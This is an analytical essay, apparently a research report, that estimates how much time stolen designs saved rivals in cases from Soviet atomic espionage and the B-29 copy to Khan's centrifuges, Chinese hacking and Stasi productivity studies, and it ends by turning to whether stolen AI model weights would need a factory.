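Tens of thousands of people had worked on the American project by August 1945. Most knew little about the bomb, but the barriers to information were uneven. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, notes that Fuchs was one of only three Britons with complete access to the gaseous diffusion work in New York. The British had vouched for him, and the Americans inquired no further. Greenglass, who had no scientific training, learned far more than his job in a machine shop required.

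Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Fourteen months later, in October 1945, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The Americans were still working out the design for most of that time, and they first tested the bomb only three months before Beria received the plan.

### From the plan to a working bomb

The third interval, from transfer to a working copy, lasted three years and ten months and ended when the Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

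The Soviets spent some of that time checking the stolen information. Two spies had supplied the implosion design independently, which gave Soviet leaders some assurance that it was not American disinformation. But Beria remained suspicious, and just after the Soviet test in 1949 he asked a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether the explosion had looked the same.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from. Many assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Because the intelligence could not be cited as evidence, the scientists had to establish the results again themselves. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory and did see some of the material, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work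 quickly. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the wider strategy followed the Manhattan Project's route, with work on both plutonium and enriched uranium.

Spies could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough. It discovered large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in eastern Europe. Problems with the first plutonium reactor forced it to close for a year. The enrichment plants had worse problems and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

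The project also had a low priority until the Americans used the bomb. In May 1945, when they already had years of intelligence, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, so the test that shocked the Americans was about two years behind the Soviet schedule.

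### How much time did the atomic spies save?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Pontecorvo, a physicist, had fled to the Soviet Union the year before. The committee argued that stolen information spared the Soviet Union many false starts. The United States had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before it learned that gaseous diffusion was by far the best. The committee also reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further on if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945.

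That reasoning doesn't fit the first Soviet bomb very well. The bomb used plutonium, so a better way to enrich uranium cannot have done much to hasten it. Pontecorvo disappeared a year after the test, and the committee had no proof that he had spied before then. The committee was judging the effect on the whole programme, for which the uranium process did matter, so its figure of 18 months does not establish how much later the 1949 test would have come without espionage.

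Other estimates come with less reasoning. Holloway thinks the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Federation of American Scientists cites "some estimates" of about two years. The date of the next Soviet bomb provides a rough check on these figures. In September 1951, two years after testing its copy of the American bomb, the Soviet Union tested a lighter design that its own scientists had developed. Without the American plans, its first bomb might have been of this kind. That bomb might have come before 1951 if the designers had not been busy copying, or later if they had needed to discover more about plutonium unaided.

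A stolen design saves time only if the project would otherwise have had to wait for one. Soviet plants had made enough plutonium for one bomb by about June 1949, and the test followed in August. If Khariton's laboratory could have had its own design ready by then, the stolen one saved no time. The spies also helped in other ways. Before Soviet scientists had plutonium to experiment on, they learned from Fuchs that it tends to split spontaneously, which affects how a bomb has to work. But Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building his first experimental reactor, so that find may have been worth nearly as much as the spying.

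The Soviet bomb project also learned from public information. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could work, and in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that omitted many details but showed what had to be done. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist and a textbook. Any estimate of the time saved by spying will be too high if it assumes that the Soviet project would otherwise have known none of this.

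Comparing the date of the first Soviet test with American predictions is an unreliable way to judge how much time spying saved. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* pointed to mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb, though it allowed for one in 1950. Measured against the later date, the Soviet Union was almost four years early. When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for their part in Greenglass's spying, he said they had given the Russians the bomb years before America's best scientists expected it.

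But those forecasts were poor. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* found that they ranged from two years to never. General Groves of the Manhattan Project expected a monopoly of at least 20 years. He also believed that the West controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, and the CIA later admitted that it had underestimated Soviet ore. The scientists at Los Alamos, who better understood how hard the physics was, said in September 1945 that other countries might need only a few years. The gap between forecast and test therefore reflects American overconfidence as well as Soviet spying.

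Stolen designs saved the Soviet nuclear programme one to two years, on what seems the most reasonable estimate. The American monopoly lasted four years, so on that estimate it would have lasted five or six without the theft.

### The hydrogen bomb, and a stolen false lead

The dates of the first hydrogen bomb tests can be very misleading. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air Force officer's thesis, treats this nine-month gap as confirmation of how much the Americans had lost to espionage.

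Holloway's account suggests that the Soviet hydrogen bomb did not come from stolen designs. In 1948 Fuchs passed on details of an early American concept called the classical Super. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs and showed the stolen material to only one of them. The successful idea came from the other group, where Andrei Sakharov proposed alternating layers of nuclear material. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this design in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. The two-stage device that the Americans had tested in 1952 yielded ten megatons, 25 times as much. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, and Holloway believes that its scientists worked out that design themselves too.

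Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union got the classical Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, to work. Stolen research in progress includes its owner's mistakes, so the Soviet group that had seen the American material may have been worse off for it.

### A bomber and a missile

The Soviet Union got the B-29, America's most advanced bomber, without recruiting any spies. Between July and November 1944, three crews that had run into trouble after raids on Japan and Japanese-held Manchuria landed their aircraft intact near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union, which was neutral in the Pacific war, kept the planes, so access and transfer took no time.

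In June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart, kept a second as a reference and flew a third. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Tupolev had built large bombers before, and Soviet factories had made American aircraft engines under licence in the 1930s. The United States could not keep the B-29 to a small group. It bought 3,690 of them during the war, by Brow's figures, and sent them over enemy territory, where an intact aircraft would expose the whole design if it were captured.

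The Sidewinder, an American missile that homes in on engine heat, entered service in 1956. Taiwanese pilots fired some at Chinese fighters in September 1958. In the usual account, one lodged in a Chinese aircraft without exploding and the pilot flew it home, though in some versions the Chinese picked it up off the ground. China passed it to the Soviet Union some months later, and the Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service by about 1961. As with the bomber, Soviet engineers could work out the design from the recovered weapon itself. They already made guided missiles for fighters, and the Sidewinder was unusually simple, with few moving parts.

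### Centrifuges from the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in high-speed centrifuges. Late in 1974 Khan spent time at Urenco's plant translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He seems to have started as an ordinary employee and offered to help Pakistan only after India's nuclear test of May 1974.

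Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistan first enriched uranium with centrifuges in 1978, a little over three years after he saw the German documents, and had weapons-grade material in the early 1980s. The country already had nuclear scientists and an enrichment project, and it could buy much of the equipment in Europe. The number of people who could have taken the same documents is unknown, but the work was spread over three countries and their subcontractors.

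Khan's network later sold the technology to other states. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium in a working cascade (a chain of linked centrifuges) until April 2006. Libya began buying in 1997 and still had no working plant when it gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003. Both could buy much the same designs as Pakistan had, so the large differences in the time to a working plant must have come mainly from the buyers' circumstances.

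### Aircraft data from company networks

In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping two hackers in China's military steal aircraft data. He told them which people and files to target and translated what they took. Prosecutors said the hackers entered Boeing's network around the start of 2010 and obtained about 630,000 files on the C-17, a large military transport plane.

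China's Y-20 transport, which looks a lot like the C-17, first flew in January 2013 and entered service in 2016, initially with Russian engines. China had started the programme several years before the break-in, so the files cannot be its origin, but they may have helped engineers solve particular problems.

The evidence on the F-35 fighter is thinner. American newspapers reported in 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about it from contractors, starting as early as 2007. The most sensitive files were reportedly on computers with no internet connection. More than a thousand suppliers in several countries worked on the aircraft, so a hacker had many networks to try. China's FC-31, which resembles the F-35 in some respects, first flew in October 2012, and a naval version, the J-35, entered service in about 2025. China denies stealing the data, and it was already flying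 another stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2011.

Reynolds (2024), in *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, examined three cases in which China illegally acquired American military technology between the 1980s and the early 2010s. She concluded that China saved time and money by accepting more risk, but that its weapons fell short of American performance however much risk it took. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule. A state may also be content with a less capable aircraft if it gets one soon enough.

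### What the dates show, and which cases are missing

| Technology | When the owner had it | When the rival got access | First working version | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Tested July 1945 | August 1944; full plan by October 1945 | August 1949 | Early 1950s |
| Tu-4, from the B-29 | In combat June 1944 | July 1944 | May 1947 | 1949 |
| K-13, from the Sidewinder | In service 1956 | September 1958, through China | About 1959 | About 1961 |
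| Pakistan's centrifuges | Early 1970s | Late 1974 | 1978 | Early 1980s |
| Y-20, linked to C-17 data | In service 1995 | About 2010 | January 2013 | 2016 |
| FC-31 and J-35, linked to F-35 data | First flight December 2006 | 2007 or later | October 2012 | About 2025 |

In each row, the rival had a working system within roughly one to five years of getting the material. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because China designed those aircraft itself and nobody outside the country knows how much it used the stolen files.

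These cases are well known because the rival ended up with a bomb or an aircraft that the owner could recognise, so they don't show that theft usually succeeds within five years. Had Pakistan's centrifuges never worked, few people would remember what Khan took from the Netherlands. Outsiders know how little Libya achieved mainly because it handed over the equipment. There must be other thefts that produced nothing useful, which intelligence services know about but have no reason to publish.

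Successful thefts can stay hidden too. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Seborer's role stayed out of the histories for 70 years, although few spying operations have been researched more. A rival that uses stolen data to fix a faulty engine or improve a radar may leave no visible sign. Nobody knows how many cases are missing from the record, but the missing failures make theft look faster and more reliable than it is, and the missing successes make it look rarer.

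The time saved is an estimate even in the known cases, because it depends on how long the programme would have taken without the stolen design. A resemblance between two aircraft is weak evidence that theft helped, because teams designing a transport for the same loads and runways tend to arrive at similar shapes anyway. The table shows that a country with capable industry and strong political backing can turn a stolen design into a working weapon in a few years, but not how often such a country fails.

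### Is it better to steal the object or the plans?

The two cases that began with captured hardware were quick. The Tu-4 flew less than two years after Stalin's order, and the K-13 took perhaps a year from its arrival in the Soviet Union to its first tests. A captured aircraft is also proof that its design works, which leaves less reason to distrust it. But Soviet industry already made similar products. An atomic bomb would have taken longer whatever the Soviet Union had stolen, because the country first had to build an industry to make the plutonium.

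Engineers who have only an object can measure its parts but may not learn why a part has its shape, which details matter or how the factory made it. The Soviet microchip industry copied American circuits so closely that it reproduced flaws in the samples, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). Documents can fill these gaps. The Soviet Union legally obtained plans of the C-5, a huge American transport aircraft, and the CIA thought Soviet designers most needed information on manufacturing.

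US intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of production equipment, weapons and components that Soviet collectors had acquired in the five years to 1982, as well as over 400,000 documents, some of them unclassified. It thought this material had advanced several hundred Soviet weapons programmes. According to the magazine, the Soviet Union had a strong technological base of its own and mostly used foreign material to speed up work already under way.

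Production machinery may have been the most valuable category. The Soviet Union equipped its main microelectronics centre from scratch with Western technology. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that such acquisitions had helped cut the American lead in computers and microelectronics from 10 or 12 years in the mid-1960s to three to five years. Another official estimated that a single batch of smuggled computers and related equipment had saved Moscow five years. Both men were arguing for tighter export controls, and neither figure comes with a calculation that can be checked.

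Khan took documents and also knew where to buy the parts. His network later sold components and complete centrifuges as well as drawings, so his customers paid for help that the drawings alone did not give them.

### How long do military leads last?

Brow compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, and asked how long the owner of each kept its advantage and why.

| Technology | Length of the lead | What ended it, according to Brow |
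|---|---|---|
| British early-warning radar | About nine months in 1940 | Germany organised its own radar into an effective defence |
| American atomic bomb | 1945 to 1949 | The first Soviet test |
| American stealth aircraft | Nearly 20 years, from the mid-1980s to 2002 | China and Russia developed ways to keep American forces at a distance |

Brow considered the political situation, each country's science and industry, its security, and how well it fitted the technology into a strategy. He judged strategy and an unstable political situation most important. He thought security lengthens a lead only slightly, because rivals will spy and will start work on a response once they see the weapon in use.

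The lengths of the three leads measure different things. The atomic lead ended when a rival had its own bomb. The stealth lead ended when rivals found ways around the aircraft, which Brow dates to the year a think tank first published papers on those methods. Counting until a rival flew a stealth fighter would extend that lead to about 2010. In the radar case, Germany had the better equipment all along, and Britain's advantage was connecting its radar to a central system for directing fighters. Each case also comes from a different political era, so three examples are too few to separate the effects of politics and technology.

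Brow's own evidence makes security look more important than his ranking does. In the early 1970s most aircraft designers thought stealth was hardly worth attempting, because an aircraft has to reflect hundreds or thousands of times less radar energy before radar's detection range falls far enough to matter. The American company Lockheed found a way to achieve this, helped by a Soviet physicist's openly published paper on how waves scatter from edges. From 1976 the US government hid the project's existence as well as its details. Alan Brown, one of Lockheed's engineers, explained that secrecy also denies a rival "the knowledge that a problem has been solved". The Soviet Union had the theory before the Americans did, but nobody there knew that it was worth building an aircraft on.

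## What do statistical studies say theft is worth?

Economists have studied many thefts at once to avoid relying on a few famous successes. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimated what East Germany gained from industrial spying in the West. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) estimated what American firms lost to foreign thieves. A third study, from 1985, examined how soon companies ordinarily learn what their rivals are doing. No study in this literature measured how long a thief took to make a stolen design work, so the results can't be compared directly with the three years and ten months the Soviet Union needed to turn a plan into a bomb.

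### The Stasi's records

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had nearly 3,000 informants supplying technical information from the West, many of them mid-ranking engineers. When an item arrived, an evaluator entered the date, the source's code name and some keywords in a database. The database survived the collapse of East Germany only by luck, and it lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. It includes useless reports as well as valuable ones, so it avoids much of the bias towards successful thefts.

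State firms could request the material they wanted. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optics and electronics, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered relevant material 18 to 21 months later, between May and September 1988, but it met only part of the request.

In a June 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson matched reports to industries by keyword. They assigned just over half of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 industries, so a report labelled "Microelectronics" counted towards computers and electronics. They matched 151,627 reports, about two-thirds of them to computers and electronics. The count gives a trivial report the same weight as a complete chip design, and it doesn't show whether a factory ever used either.

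### From reports to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured the benefit by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs. If a chemical plant gets more out of the same workers and machines, its productivity has risen, and better technology is one possible reason. They calculated its growth in each industry as

growth in productivity = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

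Hypothetically, if output per worker rose by 9 per cent and capital per worker by 12 per cent, productivity would rise by about 5 per cent.

They then tested whether East German industries that received more reports did better against their West German counterparts. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, their equation is

change in gap = ρR + ηP − θG + industry effect + year effect + error

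where

- the change in the gap is over the next three years
- R is the number of reports received in the past three years, per million euros of the industry's output
- P is the difference in patenting between West and East, which stands in for research spending
- G is the gap at the start.

The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the year effect removes anything that affected all industries at once. The draft's estimate of ρ is −0.049, so one more report per million euros of output was associated with a gap about 5 per cent smaller three years later than it would otherwise have been. The average industry received about one and a half such reports in three years.

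Other factors could also affect both reports and productivity. When West German firms invent more, spies have more to steal, but the productivity gap with East Germany also widens, which would hide some of the benefit of spying. If East Germany sent spies after industries it was about to modernise anyway, the benefit would be overstated. Glitz and Meyersson tried to deal with these problems in two ways. They used the informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have chosen in response to later plans. They also used the departures of productive informants, many of whom probably stopped for unrelated reasons such as retirement.

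| Version of the calculation | Estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| Main version | −0.049 |
| Without computers and electronics | −0.043 |
| One-year periods instead of three-year periods | −0.031 |
| Based on informants in place in 1970 | −0.066 |
| Based on informants' departures | −0.121 |

The estimates are all in the same direction, and the two based on informants are not statistically different from the main one. The last estimate could be too large if West German counterintelligence caught more spies in industries that were about to advance quickly. Glitz and Meyersson also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which received none of the Stasi's information, and found no similar narrowing of the gap.

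That is fairly good evidence that the spying helped, but the size of the effect is less certain. The data cover only 16 industries, and the three-year periods overlap, so the 240 observations contain less information than 240 independent ones would. Comparing the two economies also meant converting the output of a planned economy, where officials set the prices, into euros.

### How large was the gain?

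The published paper concludes that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. In the June 2017 draft, East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a ratio 13.3 per cent lower would be about 30 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain, with productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would have been without spying.

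Earlier drafts gave smaller figures. On the same measure, the June 2017 draft implies a loss of about 6 per cent, less than half the published figure. Two months later, Meyersson and Glitz (2017) reported that the gap would have been 9.5 per cent larger without espionage. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cites a 2017 version in which East German productivity would have been 10.3 per cent lower without espionage. All these versions draw on the same archive, so the differences give some idea of how much the estimate depends on the economists' choices.

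The published figure, a loss of 13.3 per cent, equals roughly nine years of East German productivity growth at the average pace in the draft, about 4.6 per cent every three years. The gain from spying accumulated over two decades and across the whole of industry, so the figure doesn't mean that the Stasi advanced any particular technology by nine years.

Despite so much spying, East Germany did not catch up in the industry it cared about most. West German productivity in computers and electronics was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The draft estimates that the ratio would have been 6.6 without espionage.

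The spying cost little compared with what it brought in. The draft values the benefit at 4.6 billion euros in 1988, and the American Economic Association gives about 10 billion a year. A former head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at around 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. That figure probably leaves out much of what factories spent to use the reports.

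### Which thefts paid off

Most of the gain came from a small number of reports. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of the items it received, and it rated only 2.8 per cent of these "very valuable". In the draft, a report with this grade had roughly 70 times the effect of an average report. Reports graded "valuable" or "average" had no clear effect, but those graded as low value did seem to help, which suggests that the grades were unreliable or that the data are too thin to divide so finely. The broad pattern is still plausible, and it means the number of files a spy takes is a poor guide to the damage.

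Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany's productivity was already close to West Germany's. The estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps was six times that in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. Where the gaps were largest, there was no clear effect. The benefit to East Germany seems to have depended more on whether its engineers could use what they received than on how soon they would have made the same discoveries themselves.

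The time lag is an assumption. Glitz and Meyersson chose three-year periods because they thought a factory was unlikely to turn a new report into measurably higher productivity within a year. With one-year periods the effect was about two-thirds as large, so some of the benefit may have come quickly. But an industry that received many reports one year had probably received many the year before, so it is hard to tell which year's reports were responsible.

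Stealing technology led East Germany to do less research of its own. Industries that received more reports later applied for fewer patents. The draft estimates that without spying, more domestic research would have made up roughly a quarter of the lost productivity. The historian Kristie Macrakis judges the Stasi's technical spying a failure, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying crowded out research but find that productivity still rose on balance. Their data end in 1989, so they can't show whether an economy that relied on stolen technology would eventually have lost the ability to develop its own.

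*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists reasons the result might not apply today. East Germany had a planned economy and was under a trade embargo, and spying technology has since changed fundamentally. The summary suggests that the lessons still apply to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia. The embargo may matter less than it seems, because spying helped about as much in industries that could import relatively freely, according to the draft.

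### What the victims lost

East German spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity growth, probably because firms in the two countries hardly competed. American companies do compete with Chinese ones, so they can lose customers as a result of theft.

Kao and Tadepalli's March 2026 draft covers 164 attempts to steal American firms' secrets for foreign beneficiaries, compiled from court files, government announcements, think tanks and news reports. They link 129 of the cases to China. The information reached its intended recipient in 126 of the 164 cases. The 108 victims they could study in detail were listed on a stock exchange or belonged to a listed company.

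The study compared each victim with untargeted firms in the same narrow industry, from four years before the theft began to ten years after. Within five years, victims' revenue was about 40 per cent lower than the comparison implied. A victim could be that far behind and still have grown, for example if its revenue rose by 20 per cent while its competitors' doubled. Spending on research and development fell by a similar amount, though more gradually and less clearly, and the effects lasted up to a decade.

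The failed thefts help test whether thieves simply tended to pick firms that were about to decline. David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. If thieves were picking firms already headed for decline, firms like Valspar should have declined too, and on average they didn't. But firms that are easier to rob because of weak security may also be badly run in other ways, which would make them more likely to lose ground anyway. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge this, and found no significant differences beforehand between the firms that thieves robbed successfully and the others.

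A loss of 40 per cent is probably not typical. The data include only thefts that somebody detected and reported, and a company is more likely to notice and pursue a theft that hurts it badly. All the revenue losses were in cases where the victim claimed above-average damages, and they were greater in industries that spend less on research. Kao and Tadepalli favour the explanation that technology in fast-moving industries soon becomes obsolete, so a thief takes less of lasting value, though they accept that other explanations also fit the pattern. If they are right, an AI developer might recover from the theft of one model sooner than a paint company would from the theft of a formula.

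It is much less clear who gained. American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 40 per cent over ten years, but Chinese exports did not rise to match. Chinese firms may have used the technology to sell more at home, which would not appear in export figures. Kao and Tadepalli could identify a listed company as the suspect in only 27 cases, too few to measure what the thieves earned or when. The estimate of the fall in American exports is also unsettled, since Kao and Tadepalli's December 2025 draft put it at 60 per cent, less than three months before the version that gives 40 per cent.

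Oddly, the victims hardly changed how they managed innovation. They filed at least as many patents per dollar of research spending, worked with inventors in China as often as before, and kept hiring Chinese science graduates. They stayed in the Chinese market, and their managers rarely mentioned the theft when discussing results with investors. The number of Asian scientists fell more than the number of other scientists, but Kao and Tadepalli think better offers elsewhere are a more likely explanation than discrimination by employers.

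Managers may want to avoid alarming shareholders, or may be too confident of their lead. Firms may also have expected thefts and already taken the precautions they wanted. The data don't show whether a firm limited access to its files or compartmentalized its staff after a theft. The study is therefore better evidence that victims stay open to the outside world than that they neglect their security.

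### How soon do rivals find out anyway?

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about new technology. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. The second period presumably starts later, since a firm decides to develop a product before there are any details to leak.

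A spy who steals such details on the first day therefore gets them to his employer about a year sooner, on average, than ordinary leaks would. He may gain more than that, because leaks are unlikely to include complete drawings or code. Mansfield's figures are also four decades old and come from firms in general, which take fewer precautions than a weapons laboratory.

A firm that knows how a rival's product works also has much to do before it can make one. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later American study, used citations to measure how long ideas took to spread. The most common lag between one firm's work and another firm's citation of it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time taken to build on an idea and write up the result, which many firms that learn of an idea never do.

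## Why do some stolen designs take years to use, and would weights be the same?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that stolen plans no longer save much time, because getting from knowing how an advanced weapon works to making one now takes so much longer than it used to. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", a common assumption in international relations that a country can catch up cheaply because others have already paid for the research.

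Gilli and Gilli, two specialists in military technology, think copying foreign military technology works only under two conditions. The copier must have enough absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, industry and equipment to use the technology. The owner's know-how must also spread easily, which it rarely does unless somebody can write it down. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

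### What the copier's factories have to do

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part may interfere with any other, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts. With 300 parts there are about 45,000 pairs, and with 300,000 there are 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

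Factories also have to work far more precisely than they once did. On the F-117 stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil its concealment from radar. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce could go from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Today's military jet engines require machine tools more accurate than any commercial company has, so having a large car industry helps a country much less than it did then.

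A state that lacks the equipment to use a stolen design can sometimes buy that equipment. The John Walker spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

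The Soviet Union had similar trouble with Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), a Washington Post article by the Gillis, says that Soviet spies obtained designs and blueprints in the 1960s and 1970s. It quotes an intelligence analyst who thought Soviet technology and metallurgy were "not up to the job" of reconstructing them. The Soviet airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew at the end of 1968, two months before Concorde, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. Whether the theft produced a working copy depends on whether "working" means able to fly or usable by an airline. It is also unclear how much of the Tu-144 came from the stolen plans.

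### Skill that nobody wrote down

A copier needs some tacit knowledge, which is skill that practitioners have but have not written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that such skill is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that if every designer stopped work and trained no successor, the bomb would to some extent be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent part of it.

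According to a summary in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project at first expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

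The Soviet bomb is not clear evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge delays the use of a stolen design, because Soviet scientists who had the American plan were also waiting for plutonium. They may have learned the skills the plan left out while they waited, in which case the lack of those skills added little delay.

A better example is a material code-named Fogbank, which the United States made in the 1980s but failed to reproduce when it began refurbishing the warheads of its Trident missiles in the 1990s. The country had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took about ten years. The Gillis put the cost at $69 million in their newspaper article and at more than $90 million in their academic one.

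A large team's design is harder for a thief to use, because any one engineer the thief recruits knows little of it. Lockheed designed the F-117 with 50 engineers, whereas more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. Stolen files only partly make up for not having the team. Mauro Gilli told Gady of The Diplomat in an interview that stolen designs may be out of date, contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider, or omit how to produce certain materials.

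### A battleship and a stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still built ships of similar quality within three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical companies could make excellent armour and shells.

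China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had far more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Its fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, roughly as long as the Americans had spent on the F-22. The J-20 still had underpowered engines, even though China had spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Gilli and Gilli calculate that each J-20 cost only 14 to 20 per cent less than an F-22, though the prices they quote imply 16 to 30 per cent.

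The comparison doesn't show how much theft helped. Germany made little use of British secrets, so its success shows that a strong industrial country could build a battleship quickly even without stolen plans. China started from factories that had built only Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s. If China would have needed 30 years to develop the J-20 unaided, the stolen data saved it ten years, but nobody knows how long it would have taken.

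In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley raises another difficulty with comparing the two. The Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain built one, whereas stealth depended on new research. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons would be a fairer modern comparison to the Dreadnought, because they also combine existing technologies, and China has mastered them better than stealth.

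### Good enough, and much improved

A copy can be useful without matching the original. Farley points out that many industrial countries can build ballistic and cruise missiles, so whether these missiles spread depends largely on what governments decide to build or sell. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of China's current military capabilities to its absorption of foreign technology, though it accepts that advanced systems are hard to copy.

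Stolen plans can also help a state defeat a weapon it can't build. A radar designer who knows the exact shape of a stealth aircraft can work out the directions from which it reflects radar most strongly. Gady put a related objection about cheap missiles to the Gillis. The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford cost over $13 billion, while a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, so the price of one carrier would buy more than 10,000 missiles. Mauro Gilli called this "a valid objection", but noted that China was also building expensive carriers and fighters.

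China's air force has improved a lot since the Gillis wrote. According to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 paper from a British defence institute, China had about 50 relatively immature J-20s in 2020 and about 300 in service by mid-2025. RUSI estimates that China builds around 120 of the upgraded version a year. Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?* cites an estimate of about 500 J-20s delivered by mid-2026. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production.

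The engines may have improved too. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*, an unofficial Vietnamese news report, reports that new J-20s are now built with the powerful Chinese engine that Gilli and Gilli said exploded in a ground test. The Pentagon is more cautious and expects engine progress to be "gradual", according to FlightGlobal's *Pentagon report highlights China’s sixth-generation fighter progress*.

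American superiority may not have lasted as long as the Gillis expected, though they never claimed that China couldn't catch up, and production figures do not show that the J-20 now equals the F-22. Their explanation of the delay still seems sound. China spent more than 20 years building up factories and engineering teams, and it could make better use of stolen data as those improved. The Gillis wrote that theft helps most when a country is "almost there", which fits the finding that East German spying helped most in industries already close to the West's.

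### Does a stolen model need a factory?

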